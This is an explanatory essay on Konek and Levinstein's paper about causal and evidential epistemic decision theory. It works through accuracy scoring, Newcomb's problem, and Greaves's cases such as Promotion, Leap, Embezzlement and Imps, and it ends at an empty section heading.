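# Konek and Levinstein on Causal and Evidential Epistemic Decision Theory

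## Judging beliefs by accuracy: the causal and evidential versions

In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein ask how to judge degrees of belief by their accuracy when holding a belief can change whether it is true. They argue that causal decision theory, which rates an option by what it would bring about, is the right way to judge the act of adopting a belief. But they hold that the state of having a belief should be judged by how well it fits the world, which neither causal nor evidential decision theory does correctly.

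The paper came out online in 2017 and in print, in the philosophy journal *Mind*, in 2019. It answers a 2013 article in the same journal by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Most beliefs have no effect on whether they are true. For example, how confident anyone is that it rained in Lisbon last night doesn't affect whether it did. But confidence can help a nervous jumper clear a gap, and it can keep an employee from being promoted if the boss dislikes confident people. In such cases, a believer who cares about being right can either follow the evidence or pick the belief that will make itself (or other beliefs) come true.

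### Credence and accuracy

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely has credence 0.7 in rain. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability, so someone with coherent credences and credence 0.7 in rain must have credence 0.3 in no rain.

Accuracy-first epistemology is the view that closeness to the truth is the fundamental epistemic good. A credence is better the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false. On this view, norms of belief such as coherence hold because they serve accuracy. Epistemic decision theory is the tool for working out which norms do so. It is ordinary decision theory with credences in place of acts and accuracy in place of money or happiness.

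Accuracy is usually measured with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth-value of its proposition (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better, so the epistemic utility of a set of credences is its negative Brier score. Konek and Levinstein use the average instead of the sum, but this doesn't change how sets of credences over the same propositions are ranked.

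Squaring the gap may look arbitrary. The reason for it is a property called strict propriety: by a strictly proper measure, every coherent credence function expects itself to be less inaccurate than any other. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.7, and you ask how well some credence x would do. You give 0.7 to rain, in which case x scores (1 − x)², and 0.3 to no rain, in which case it scores x². The expected score is therefore

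0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x² = 0.21 + (x − 0.7)²

which is lowest at x = 0.7. Your own credence has an expected score of 0.21. Shading it down to 0.6 would give 0.22, a noncommittal 0.5 would give 0.25, and certainty of rain would give 0.30. The plain, unsquared gap fails this test. With it the expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4x, so certainty (0.30) would look better to you than the credence you have (0.42), and you would have reason to become sure of rain without having learned anything.

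An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) shows how accuracy can support a norm. Someone incoherently has credence 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation. Whichever is true, their Brier score is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Credence 0.5 in each would have given a better score, 0.50, in either case. More generally, given a continuous and strictly proper measure of accuracy, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate however the world turns out, and no coherent set has any such rival. On this argument, it is therefore irrational to be incoherent.

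That last step assumes that your beliefs don't affect how the world turns out. The encyclopedia itself gives a counterexample, in which a mind-reader controls whether X is true. If you have the incoherent credences 0.8 in X and 0.1 in its negation, the mind-reader makes X true, and your inaccuracy score is only 0.05. If you have any other credences, the mind-reader makes X false when you think it more likely than not and true when you don't, so you score at least 0.25. A coherent rival still beats the incoherent credences if the truth of X is held fixed, but if you adopted that rival, the mind-reader would make X false.

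### Savage, evidential and causal decision theory

The same problem arose in practical decision theory decades earlier. The relevant theories all evaluate an act A by averaging its utility u(A, S) over the possible states of the world S, with each utility weighted by a probability. They differ in which probability they use.

Savage's theory: Σ c(S) · u(A, S)

Evidential decision theory: Σ c(S|A) · u(A, S)

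Causal decision theory: Σ c(S‖A) · u(A, S)

Savage's theory, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), uses the agent's unconditional credence in each state. It is tacitly restricted to cases where the states do not depend on the acts. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows what goes wrong without this restriction, using the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing after studying at 1, failing after studying at −8, passing without studying at 5 and failing without studying at −2. Not studying is better by 4 if she is going to pass and by 6 if she is going to fail, so Savage's formula tells her not to study, whatever her credence that she will pass. This is absurd, because studying makes her more likely to pass. If she thinks her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not, weighting the outcomes by those chances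 gives 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

The "if" in "0.9 if she studies" can be understood in two ways. The evidential theory uses the ordinary conditional probability c(S|A), which is c(S and A) divided by c(A), or how likely the state is given the news that she does the act. The causal theory uses c(S‖A), which is how likely the state would be if she were to do the act. Konek and Levinstein model the causal quantity by imaging, which moves your credence in worlds where A is false to the worlds most like them where A is true. The two quantities can differ widely. If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, somebody else almost certainly did, so the conditional credence that someone else was the killer is near 1. But if Oswald had not killed him, very probably nobody would have, so the imaged credence is near 0.

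For the student it makes no difference which theory she uses, because studying both causes passing and is evidence of it. The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. You may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they predicted you would take it alone, and nothing if they predicted you would take both. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, the evidential expected value is $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both, so the evidential theory favours taking one. The causal theory favours taking both, because your choice can't change what is in the opaque box and the transparent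 box adds $1,000 either way.

Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so nearly always end up rich. Defenders of taking both reply that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise you to take both, whatever was in it. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus.

### Greaves's five cases

Early work in epistemic decision theory considered only cases in which an agent's credences don't affect the facts, and in those cases the three formulas agree. Greaves dropped this restriction. Her evidential version rates a candidate set of credences by its expected accuracy conditional on the agent's adopting it. Her causal version rates it by the accuracy the agent expects adopting it to bring about. Following David Lewis, she builds causation into the list of states instead of into the probabilities, but the two methods give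 the same results in her cases. She then applied both versions to five examples, each about a person who has to settle on some credences.

In Promotion, Alice is up for a promotion that her insecure boss prefers to give to people who lack confidence. If her credence that she will get it is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. Her expected Brier score is then (1 − x)³ + x³, which is 1 at either extreme and has its minimum, 0.25, at x = 1/2. Her credence causally affects her chance of promotion and is also evidence of it, so both theories favour 1/2, which Greaves thought plainly correct.

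In Leap, Bob is about to jump a chasm, and confidence improves his chance of making it. If his credence that he will make it is x, his chance is also x. His expected inaccuracy is x(1 − x), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere between. Both theories therefore tell Bob to be certain either that he will make it or that he won't, and they rank the two equally. Greaves felt pulled two ways about this case, because every credence Bob could have, extreme or middling, matches the chance it gives him.

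Embezzlement is an epistemic analogue of Newcomb's problem. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled money. The colleague is an excellent predictor of Charlie's beliefs and had the opportunity to tamper with some files that Charlie has since read. If he predicted that Charlie would have credence x in his guilt, there was a chance x that he would scramble the files, replacing each statement with its negation if a fair coin landed heads. If he scrambled them, each of the n statements now in the files is as likely to be false as true. Otherwise, all of them are true. Charlie has to choose a credence in the colleague's guilt and a credence in each of the n statements.

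The evidential theory counts Charlie's credence in the colleague's guilt as evidence about the files, and this evidence is conclusive if the predictor is never wrong. If she keeps credence 1 in the guilt, the files are scrambled, and she can do no better than credence 1/2 in each statement. Each of those credences is 1/2 away from the truth, which lowers her epistemic utility by 1/4. She is exactly right about the guilt, so her expected epistemic utility with n statements is −n/4. If she instead has credence 0 in the guilt, the files are intact, and she can have credence 1 in every statement and be right about all of them. She is then as wrong as possible about the guilt, so her expected epistemic utility is −1. With three statements, she does better to believe what the evidence shows (−0.75 against −1). With four, the two options are equal, and with five or more, the evidential theory favours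 denying the guilt. This is an epistemic bribe, an offer of greater overall accuracy in return for believing something against the evidence.

A compromise does not help her. With credence x in the guilt, each statement has probability 1 − x/2 of being true, and that is also the best credence to have in it. The total expected Brier score is

(1 − x)² + n(x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + (n/4 − 1)(2x − x²)

and since 2x − x² climbs steadily from 0 to 1 as x does, the best credence is 1 when n is below four and 0 when n is above it. At n = 4 every credence in the guilt does equally well.

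On the causal theory, the bribe gives Charlie no reason to deny the guilt. The colleague has already made his prediction and either scrambled the files or did not. Let r be Charlie's credence that he did. Each statement then has probability 1 − r/2, and would have had that probability whatever she came to believe about the colleague. The statements therefore contribute the same expected loss to every option, and her credence in the guilt affects only the term (1 − x)². She should keep credence 1, however many statements there are. She will end up less accurate than a colleague of hers who could manage the denial, just as people who take both boxes end up poorer than people who take one, but her denial would not have repaired any of the statements. Most people's intuitions about what it is rational to believe agree with the causal theory here, and more firmly, I would guess, than their intuitions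 about what to do with the two boxes.

In the case called Arrogance, Dean wonders whether he is arrogant. He believes that most people who think they are arrogant are not, and that most people who are sure they are modest are arrogant. Specifically, he thinks that, given that he ends up with credence x that he is arrogant, the probability that he is arrogant is 1 − x. His credence is only a symptom of his arrogance or modesty, not a cause of it. The evidential theory treats this case exactly like Promotion and favours a credence of 1/2.

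Under the causal theory, the credence that looks best can keep changing. Suppose Dean starts with credence 0.8 that he is arrogant. His beliefs don't affect whether he is arrogant, so strict propriety guarantees that 0.8 looks best to him. But once he notices that he is settling on 0.8, this new evidence puts the probability that he is arrogant at 0.2. Now 0.2 looks best, but settling on 0.2 would be evidence that puts the probability back at 0.8. Causal decision theorists know this instability from practical cases such as Death in Damascus, in which a man knows that Death has predicted which of two cities he will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. The more he leans towards one city, the better the other looks.

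Greaves's repair, taken from the practical literature, makes deliberation part of the theory. The agent feeds each new inclination back into the credences used for judging the options, shifts a little towards whatever now looks best, and repeats this until nothing changes. Only credences where this process settles count as rational. For Dean it settles only at 1/2, since any other credence becomes evidence against itself. The repair does not change the verdict on Charlie, who stays at credence 1 in the guilt, becomes sure that the colleague scrambled the files, and settles on 1/2 for each statement.

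| Case | Link between credence and truth | Evidential theory | Causal theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | causal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | causal | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Embezzlement, more than four statements | evidence only | 0 in the guilt | 1 in the guilt |
| Arrogance | evidence only | 1/2 | unstable; 1/2 after the deliberational repair |
| Imps | causal | 0 in the child before her | 0 in the child before her |

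The case in the last row defeated Greaves's theories. Emily is walking through a garden where a child is playing in plain view. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − 0.5x. *Accuracy and the Imps*, a reply to Greaves, describes her choice as one between two sets of credences. She can have credence 1 that there is a child in front of her and 1/2 that each of the others will come out, or credence 0 that there is a child in front of her and 1 that each of the others will. The first set has an expected Brier score of 10 × 1/4 = 2.5, and the second scores exactly 1.

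These numbers match those of Embezzlement with n = 10, and so does the whole curve. Konek and Levinstein derive an expected score of 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which is what the formula for Charlie's files gives for ten statements. The evidential theory therefore favours the bribe for the same reason as before, but the causal theory no longer has its ground for refusing it. Charlie could say that the contents of the files were already fixed, but Emily can't say the same of the children's choices, because they have yet to decide and her belief will influence them. Deliberation doesn't help either. If she inclines towards credence 0, she becomes sure that all ten will come out, and she still sees that any higher credence would make them less likely to, so she has no reason to move away from 0.

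Changing the measure of accuracy does not solve the problem either. Konek and Levinstein grant that in this particular garden, taking the bribe improves expected accuracy only on some measures, but they add that for any measure someone can construct a case in which it does. On the logarithmic score, for example, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the credence you gave to whichever of a proposition and its negation is true. Credence 0 in a truth therefore gets an infinite penalty, which rules out outright denial for Emily, but she still does better by coming close to it. With natural logarithms, believing the evidence has an expected penalty of about 6.9, while lowering her credence in the child before her to about 0.06, and matching her credences in the others to their chances, reduces it to about 4.2. Giving extra weight to the proposition about the child in plain view could remove the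 bribe, but putting more children in the summerhouse would restore it.

Greaves thought this happens because any reasonable measure rates a person's credences as a whole, and a total can always rise when one part falls. She inferred that accuracy-first epistemology, the leading attempt to explain rational belief by its good results, does not capture what people ordinarily mean by epistemic rationality. Konek and Levinstein accept the calculation for Imps but deny that it measures the rationality of Emily's beliefs, because they think it rates the act of adopting them.

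## Why acts and states of belief are valued differently

Konek and Levinstein distinguish an epistemic act, the event of coming to have credences, from an epistemic state, the condition of having them. Emily's act influences the children in the summerhouse, and her resulting state is a more or less accurate picture of the garden. If she has taken the bribe, she knows that credence 1 in all eleven children would fit the garden better than her own credences do. She also knows that adopting credence 1 in all of them would probably keep some indoors. Konek and Levinstein explain this conflict by arguing that acts and states are good for different reasons.

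### Direction of fit

Philosophers often say that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit, meaning that beliefs should match the world, while in acting on a desire we try to make the world match it. Some, such as Michael Smith, take this to be a fact about psychology. On his view, a belief tends to disappear when its holder perceives that it is false, while a desire tends to persist and disposes its holder to bring about what they want. Konek and Levinstein instead read it as a claim about where the mistake lies when mind and world don't match, an idea they find in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957).

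Anscombe imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record could have exactly the same words on them. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and he can't fix it by changing the list. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record.

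Konek and Levinstein draw two theories of the good from this. In their theory of practical good, which they call praxic good, an act is valuable to the extent that it makes the world satisfy the agent's desires. In their theory of epistemic good, a state of belief is valuable to the extent that it is close to the truth. They add that if God believes there is now light when there isn't, the belief has no epistemic value, even if it causes light to appear. Once there is light, the belief is valuable because it is true, not because of what it caused. They claim only that direction of fit shows what is good about beliefs and acts, not that it can define what beliefs and desires are.

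### The value of an act

To put numbers on this, let a world w be a possibility detailed enough to settle every proposition the agent has a credence in, and let u(w) be how much she wants w to be actual. An act is good at w if w is desirable and the act helps to make it actual. Konek and Levinstein measure the help by comparing how likely w would be if she did the act with how likely she thinks it is now. The value of act A at world w is then

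[c(w‖A)/c(w)] · u(w)

Suppose a world has utility 10, you have credence 0.3 in it, and it would have probability 0.4 if you acted. The act's value there is (0.4/0.3) × 10, or about 13.3. An evidential decision theorist puts the ordinary conditional probability in the numerator instead:

[c(w|A)/c(w)] · u(w)

On this view, an act is good to the extent that it is evidence that the world is a desirable one.

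Konek and Levinstein use a story about a sniper to show how much the two measures can differ. You wake up on a roof with a rifle and no memory of who you are. A despot is about to speak in the square below, and three government snipers are taking aim at him. You might be a lone vigilante, or a patsy the government left there to take the blame. If you have the nerve to shoot, you are probably the vigilante. But the despot's security team is good at discovering vigilantes' plans, so if you are one, it has almost certainly added extra protection. Your shooting would therefore be evidence that the despot will survive, even though the shot itself can only make his death more likely.

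Without extra security, each of the three snipers has a 90% chance of hitting him and you have a 75% chance. With it, each sniper has a 20% chance and you have a 1% chance. If the shots are independent, the snipers all miss with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 when there is extra security, so your shot raises the chance that somebody hits him from 48.8% to 49.3% (Konek and Levinstein give these as about 48% and 49%). Without extra security, your shot raises it from 99.9% to 99.98%.

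They don't say how likely extra security is, so suppose, for illustration, that your credence in it is 0.5 overall, 0.9 given that you shoot and 0.1 given that you don't. Suppose also that the despot's death has utility 1 and his survival 0. Your shot can't affect whether the security team has already acted, so the causal theory uses 0.5 for both options:

Shoot: 0.5 × 0.493 + 0.5 × 0.9998 ≈ 0.746

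Don't shoot: 0.5 × 0.488 + 0.5 × 0.999 ≈ 0.744

The evidential theory uses the conditional credences:

Shoot: 0.9 × 0.493 + 0.1 × 0.9998 ≈ 0.544

Don't shoot: 0.1 × 0.488 + 0.9 × 0.999 ≈ 0.948

The causal case for shooting is weak, but it holds whether or not there is extra security. There is also a strong evidential case against shooting, though it doesn't depend on the shot making your goal harder to achieve. Konek and Levinstein think an act is good because of what it does to satisfy your desires, and that only the causal measure captures this. Someone who already favours the evidential theory could reject this premise, and the story gives them no new reason to accept it.

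### One rule for acts and states

The value of an act or state depends on which world is actual, and you don't know which one is. Konek and Levinstein therefore propose a general rule: prefer whatever you estimate to be more valuable. Your estimate is normally the expected value, which is the average over worlds weighted by your unconditional credences. (They make an exception for some cases like Greaves's, in which an agent knowingly has credences that differ from the chances.)

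Applied to acts, with value measured causally, the rule gives

Σ c(w) · [c(w‖A)/c(w)] · u(w) = Σ c(w‖A) · u(w) = Σ c(S‖A) · u(A, S)

In the first step, c(w) cancels. For the world with utility 10, for example, 0.3 × 13.3 is the same as 0.4 × 10. The second step groups the worlds into states. When you suppose that you do A, only worlds in which you do A have positive probability, and all such worlds within one state have the same utility, provided that the outcomes include everything you care about. The result is causal decision theory. The same steps lead from the evidential measure of value to evidential decision theory.

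For a state of belief p, the value at w is −I(p, w), where I is inaccuracy, such as the Brier score. The rule then gives

−Σ c(w) · I(p, w)

Nothing cancels, so the unconditional credences remain. The result is Savage's formula, which gives the wrong result for acts that influence the states. On Konek and Levinstein's account, Savage was wrong to treat an act's value at a world as just the utility of that world, because this holds only if the act doesn't affect how likely the state is. But a belief's value at a world is just its accuracy there, so the formula is right for beliefs even when they affect how likely the states are.

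They also apply the rule to the act of adopting p, for someone who cares about nothing but accuracy. Its value is

−Σ c(w‖adopting p) · I(p, w)

People can't usually adopt a belief at will, and Konek and Levinstein leave open whether adopting one is strictly an action. They think we can still judge the adoption by its effects, as we would an action. But we can't judge it directly for accuracy, because only the resulting state of belief represents the world.

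A variation on Anscombe's story shows how the two formulas can give different results. Suppose the shopper can read the detective's notebook and likes to buy what the detective expects. She has written down a credence of 0.6 that he will buy butter, so his chance of buying it is 0.6. If she became certain and wrote that down, he would definitely buy it. Counting only the proposition about butter, becoming certain has an expected inaccuracy of 0, while keeping credence 0.6 has one of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. But when she rates certainty as a state, she uses her current credences, which give a 0.4 chance that he won't buy butter and certainty is as wrong as possible. The state of certainty therefore has an expected inaccuracy of 0.4, compared with 0.24 for credence 0.6. She should prefer the state of having credence 0.6, but if accuracy is all she wants, she should prefer the act of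 becoming certain.

The derivation for acts requires every world to have credence above zero, which Konek and Levinstein assume for simplicity. This assumption matters for epistemic acts. If the detective is certain what her own credences are, she gives credence 0 to every world in which she has different credences, so the ratio meant to measure the value of adopting those different credences involves dividing by zero. The causal formula still works because it contains no such division, but in that case it doesn't follow from this measure of value.

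The measure also needs a meaningful zero for utility. If you subtract 20 from the utility of every world, the value of 13.3 in the earlier example becomes −13.3. Konek and Levinstein reply that causal impact has a natural zero, since no act can do anything to make a contradiction true. That doesn't supply a zero for utility, the other quantity being multiplied. But the choice of zero for utility doesn't affect which act you should prefer, because subtracting 20 from every utility lowers every act's total by 20.

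Konek and Levinstein also consider the worry that the value of an act is "doubly subjective". It depends on the agent's desires, as one would expect, but also on her credences, even though she is meant to be estimating something about the world. They reply that we could replace the ratio c(w‖A)/c(w) with the act's objective causal impact at w. The agent doesn't know this impact, but her best estimate of it, given that w is actual, is that same ratio, so the total is unchanged.

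This reply needs some repair, because Konek and Levinstein treat objective impact as a number fixed by each world. Given that w is actual, the impact is the same for every agent, so there is nothing left to estimate, yet the ratio can differ from one agent to another. The reply works only if the worlds in the formula leave some causal facts open. The theory of epistemic good doesn't have this problem, because the inaccuracy of p at w doesn't depend on anybody's credence in w.

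### Joyce's general theory

The philosopher James Joyce had already brought the causal and evidential theories under one rule, but he located their disagreement elsewhere. In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2000), he argued that an agent should evaluate each act on the supposition that she performs it, an idea he credits to Richard Jeffrey, the founder of evidential decision theory. To suppose something is to replace your credences with coherent ones that give the supposition probability 1. The new credences must also give each proposition at least the probability you had given to that proposition and the supposition both being true. Ordinary conditional probability and imaging both meet these conditions, and the evidential and causal theories differ only in which they use.

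Joyce's *A General Theory of Conditional Beliefs* (1999) distinguishes evidential from causal decision theorists by how they suppose an act. Evidential decision theorists use the indicative mood, which never requires you to give up anything you are certain of, such as that somebody killed Kennedy. Causal decision theorists use the subjunctive mood, which lets you give up that certainty when you suppose that Oswald had not killed him.

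According to Joyce, causal and evidential decision theorists agree that "all value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective", but disagree about which perspective to use. The news value of a proposition is how desirable it would be to learn that it is true. Konek and Levinstein instead hold that both sides use the same perspective, the agent's unconditional credences, but disagree about which quantity to estimate from it.

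Joyce's account and Konek and Levinstein's lead to the same choices between acts. Konek and Levinstein prefer their own because it also covers states of belief. Joyce's rule requires you to suppose that you perform the act, and it isn't obvious what, if anything, you should suppose when you rate a state of belief. On Konek and Levinstein's rule, you specify what makes a state good, and that determines which credences to use.

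But the general rule gives the argument about states little support, because it can be made to yield any alternative set of weights. You divide those weights by your unconditional credences and count the result as a factor in the value. Konek and Levinstein obtain both the causal and the evidential theory this way. The argument therefore rests on the claim that a state's value at a world is its accuracy there, with no such factor added.

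### The choice of states

Greaves had objected to using Savage's formula for credences because its results depend on how one divides the possibilities into states. In the example of the student deciding whether to study, not studying scores higher under Savage's formula if the states are passing and failing. Suppose instead that the states are that she would pass either way (probability 0.2), pass only if she studied (0.7), or fail either way (0.1). The formula then gives 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, the same as the calculation that used her chances of passing. A defender of the formula must say which division is correct, and Greaves pointed out that doing so would replace the original theory with a different one.

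Konek and Levinstein reply that no plausible epistemic decision theory gives the same result for every way of dividing the possibilities. If you are certain of X but not of Y, the expected inaccuracy of your credences is 0 for X and higher for Y. This is true, but it concerns which propositions one scores, and Greaves's objection would still apply if everyone agreed on that. Joyce thinks that any reasonable theory of choice must be independent of the division into states, but by this he means that an act should have the same expected utility however finely one divides the possibilities.

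Their other reply is better. Accuracy-first epistemology evaluates a person's whole set of credences, so the right states are the worlds that settle the truth of every proposition in the set. A coarser division would not determine how inaccurate the whole set is. This is a principled reason for their choice, and Greaves's causal version has to choose a division too. But the reply doesn't show that the detective should rate certainty about the butter by what she expects the shopper to do now, rather than by what he would do if she were certain.

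### Does direction of fit support the conclusion?

Even if a belief is good only for matching the world, you still have to choose which world to compare it with when you rate credences you don't have. You could use the actual world, in which you have your present credences, or the world as it would be if you had the others. If you use the second, you are still rating the credences only on how well they would match the world if you held them, not on what they would cause.

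This second approach also satisfies Konek and Levinstein's general rule. It scores p at each world w by how inaccurate p is in the most similar world where you have credences p. The average of these scores, weighted by your unconditional credences, is Σ c(w‖adopting p) · I(p, w), because imaging moves your credence in each world to that most similar world. So an advocate of the causal formula can agree that beliefs are good for fitting the world, estimate their fit from unconditional credences, and still reject Konek and Levinstein's conclusion.

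The example about God doesn't settle this either. God's belief is false because it is about whether there is light now. If God had instead believed that there would be light in a moment, and this had caused the light, the belief would have been true from the start. Most of Emily's credences are also about what will happen after she forms them.

Konek and Levinstein also need the claim that a state of belief is a picture of the world, to be compared with the world as it is, whether or not anyone has that state. They say that preferences between states apply regardless of who is in them, and they compare the evaluator to a pure observer, who sees no special value in influencing what she studies. This is somewhat plausible. If a second detective had kept a different record, we would check both records against what is in the basket, not check the second against what the man would have bought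 if he had read it. But this is an extra premise about what we evaluate when we evaluate a belief, and it doesn't follow from Anscombe's distinction.

Konek and Levinstein argue explicitly only against weighting states causally. They say that you shouldn't multiply a state's inaccuracy by c(w‖adopting p)/c(w), because beliefs aren't valuable for influencing the world. An evidential decision theorist, who would use c(w|adopting p)/c(w), can accept that reason and still keep this weighting, since being evidence of something is not the same as causing it. But the positive half of their theory excludes both ratios. If a record is good only for matching what is in the basket, it isn't any better because the detective's writing it is a sign of what the man bought.

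If you know what your credences are, your unconditional credences already reflect that evidence, so the evidential theorist doesn't need to condition on having a belief to take all the evidence into account. The causal, evidential and unconditional weightings agree about the state you are actually in and can differ only about the alternatives. The dispute is about whether you should rate those alternatives by the world you think you are in, or by a world in which you have them.

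Konek and Levinstein also argue that acts should be left out of epistemic rationality. If we judge adopting a belief by how much accuracy it brings about, we have no reason not to judge building the Large Hadron Collider or reading your sister's diary the same way. Your beliefs may be less accurate if you don't read the diary, but leaving it unread isn't epistemically irrational. They conclude that judging an act by its results is a practical evaluation, even when the result you want is accuracy.

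They add that "the act of adopting a belief" may not refer to a single thing to evaluate. Suppose Emily can reach any set of credences by flipping either of two mental switches. If she flips one, the children in the summerhouse respond to her credence as before, but if she flips the other, each comes out with chance 1/2 whatever she believes. The two ways of adopting credence 0 that there is a child before her then differ in expected accuracy, even though both put her in the same state of belief.

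## What the theory says about the problem cases

On Konek and Levinstein's account of epistemic value, an agent is epistemically irrational if and only if she prefers some other credal state (a complete set of credences) to her own, or ought to prefer one given her evidence. She should prefer whichever state she estimates to be least inaccurate, so she is rational if her evidence gives her no reason to think that other credences fit the world better than hers.

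### What the test assumes

Konek and Levinstein assume that agents know their own credences. Emily knows that each child in the summerhouse will come out with chance 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. Because she also knows x, she knows the chance. Real people know their own minds less well, and Isaacs and Levinstein drop the assumption for practical decisions in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*.

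The theory also needs an exception to its rule that an agent's estimate is the expected value calculated from her own credences. If Emily takes the bribe, she has credence 0 that there is a child in front of her, but her expected inaccuracy by her own credences is 0, so she would pass the test. Anyone else with coherent credences would pass too, however badly those credences fitted the evidence, because the measure is strictly proper.

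Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle they call Deference to Chance. If an agent is certain that the objective chances, given her evidence, yield a particular expected inaccuracy for a credal state, that figure is her best estimate, even if her own credences yield another. There is a child in front of Emily, so the chance that there is one is 1. If she knows this, she must count her credence of 0 as completely inaccurate and estimate her own inaccuracy at 1.

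They defend the principle with an argument that Richard Pettigrew used for the Principal Principle, the widely accepted norm that credences should match known chances. If an agent replaces her own estimate with the one based on the chances, the new estimate has higher expected accuracy than the old one according to every chance function compatible with her evidence.

Konek and Levinstein admit that Deference to Chance is not fully general, because a bribe could reward inaccurate credences about the chances themselves. Suppose the summerhouse children respond to how sure Emily is that the chance of a child being in front of her is 1. If she makes herself certain that this chance is 0, deferring to the chances as she sees them will not lead her to prefer another state. They reply that they only need the principle for the cases they discuss.

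But the problem also affects the original case. In Konek and Levinstein's version, the bribed Emily is certain that the chance of a child being in front of her is 1 and yet has credence 0 that there is one. Someone who had really persuaded herself not to believe her eyes would probably have changed her mind about the chance too. The theory can still count her as irrational, because its test covers what she ought to prefer given her evidence, which still includes the child. But that verdict depends on a claim about what the evidence supports, and accuracy-first epistemology was supposed to explain such claims by the value of accuracy. It might be able to, but the explanation would have to work even where believing against the evidence produces more accuracy.

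### Imps

If accuracy is all Emily wants, taking the bribe is her best act, with an expected inaccuracy of 1 against 2.5 for refusing it.

But once she has taken it, she knows that all eleven children will be in the garden. She must then estimate that having credence 1 in all of them has inaccuracy 0, while her own state has inaccuracy 1, so she is epistemically irrational. If she adopted credence 1 in all eleven, however, each summerhouse child would come out with chance only 1/2, and her expected inaccuracy would rise to 10 × 1/2 = 5. On Konek and Levinstein's theory, this is a reason not to perform the act of adopting those credences, but it has no bearing on which state is better.

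If Emily refuses the bribe, she has credence 1 in the child in front of her and 1/2 in each of the others, which matches the chances. She estimates her own inaccuracy at 2.5 and the bribed state's at 1 + 10 × 1/2 = 6, even though she knows that the bribed state would score only 1 if she adopted it. Strict propriety guarantees that she also estimates every other state to be more inaccurate than her own, so she is rational.

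Taking part of the bribe is irrational too. If Emily's credence in the child in front of her is 0.8, the others each have chance 0.6 of coming out. With credences to match, she estimates her own inaccuracy at 0.04 + 10 × 0.24 = 2.44. Raising only the 0.8 to 1 lowers the estimate to 2.40. In general, if her credence in the child in front of her is x, she ought to prefer a state whose estimated inaccuracy is lower by (1 − x)², which is her error about that child. The estimate for the other ten is the same in both states, so adding more children to the summerhouse could never make the bribe epistemically rational. The theory still adds up inaccuracy over all her credences, as Greaves said any reasonable measure would, but it holds the chances fixed when it compares states, so she gains nothing by giving up accuracy about one child.

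The verdict on the bribed state also doesn't depend on which propositions go into the total, since Emily ought to prefer another state to it either way. *Accuracy and the Imps* argues for including compound propositions, such as that the first two summerhouse children both come out. If these are included, taking the bribe roughly doubles Emily's inaccuracy, so it becomes a bad act as well.

### Leap and Promotion

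Bob would do best to become certain that he will clear the chasm or certain that he won't. But suppose his credence in success is 0.7. He knows that his chance of success is also 0.7, so he estimates that his current credence has an inaccuracy of 0.21 and that certainty of success has an inaccuracy of 0.30, even though becoming certain would reduce his inaccuracy to 0. Whatever credence Bob has, he knows that it matches his chance, so no other credence looks more accurate to him. The theory therefore permits every credence from 0 to 1.

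Jennifer Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, argues that middling credences are reasonable in a similar case, where your chance of managing a handstand equals your credence that you will. Learning about this link gives you no more reason to expect success than failure. You might also have good evidence from past experience that you tend to stay unsure in such situations. And it would be odd if the evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

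Carr also considers scoring credences by how close they are to the chances rather than to the truth, which would permit any credence in the handstand case. Her two objections to this proposal also apply to Konek and Levinstein's test. One concerns conditionalization, the norm that when you learn something, your new credences should be your old ones conditional on what you learned. Suppose that before Bob learned how confidence affects his jumping, his credence in success conditional on that information was 0.5. Conditionalization then requires him to have credence 0.5 once he learns it. But he would also pass the test with 0.9, because the test applies only to the state he ends up in.

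Carr's other objection uses an example in which you learn that the chance of some proposition will be 0.5 higher or lower than whatever credence you adopt, unless you adopt 0.79, in which case the chance will be 0.79. Only that credence passes the test, but Carr points out that this is no reason to think your evidence supports the proposition to degree 0.79. It seems possible to match the known chances and still not have the credence your evidence supports, which is a problem for a test meant to give the whole of epistemic rationality.

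In Promotion, Alice's best act is to adopt credence 1/2. Suppose instead that her credence is 0.2, so that her chance of being promoted is 0.8. She then estimates the states of having credence 0.2 and credence 0.8 as follows:

Credence 0.2: 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.52

Credence 0.8: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

She ought to prefer credence 0.8 to her own, so she is irrational. But if she moved to 0.8, her chance would fall to 0.2, and she would then prefer her old credence. Her credence matches her chance only at 1/2, so that is the only credence that passes.

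Konek and Levinstein agree with Greaves that 1/2 is the only rational credence, but they deny that accuracy recommends it in any simple way. If Alice has credence 0.2, she estimates that credence 1/2 has an inaccuracy of 0.25, which is better than her estimate for her own credence but worse than her estimate for credence 0.8. If her credence is anything other than 1/2, she will rank some other credence above 1/2.

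### Embezzlement and Arrogance

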